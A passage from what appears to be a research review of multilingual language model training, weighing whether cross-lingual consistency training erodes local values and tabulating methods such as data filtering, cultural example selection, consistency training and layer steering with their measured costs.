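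All of this evidence concerns knowledge, so a similar loss for values is an inference. A model could lose the knowledge of what Greeks eat at Easter without changing its answers about family duty. To measure any such loss, researchers could train a model to answer consistently across languages, test it on dilemmas that local people have judged, and report both the flip rate and how well its answers match the local judgments.

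| Method | Stage | Outcome measured | Known or likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing poor translations | Pretraining | Language skill | Less text in small languages |
| Filtering publishers and topics (*TildeOpen LLM*) | Pretraining | None | Loss of legitimate text on the same topics |
| Selecting cultural examples (Sahu and colleagues) | Post-training | Norms, bias, knowledge and mathematics | 5 points in mathematics |
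| Consistency training (Liu and colleagues) | Post-training | Factual consistency and accuracy | Up to 11.7 points of English accuracy, depending on the weights |
| Matching prompts across languages (Bu and colleagues) | Post-training | Safe answers | Possible needless refusals |
| English-only refusal training (Krasnodębska and colleagues) | Post-training | Harmful answers | Answers in the wrong language from the smaller model |
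| Cross-lingual optimization (Han and colleagues) | Post-training | Shared and local knowledge | 3.4 points of local knowledge |
| Steering at two layers (Han and colleagues) | While answering | Shared and local knowledge | Recovers only part of the local loss |
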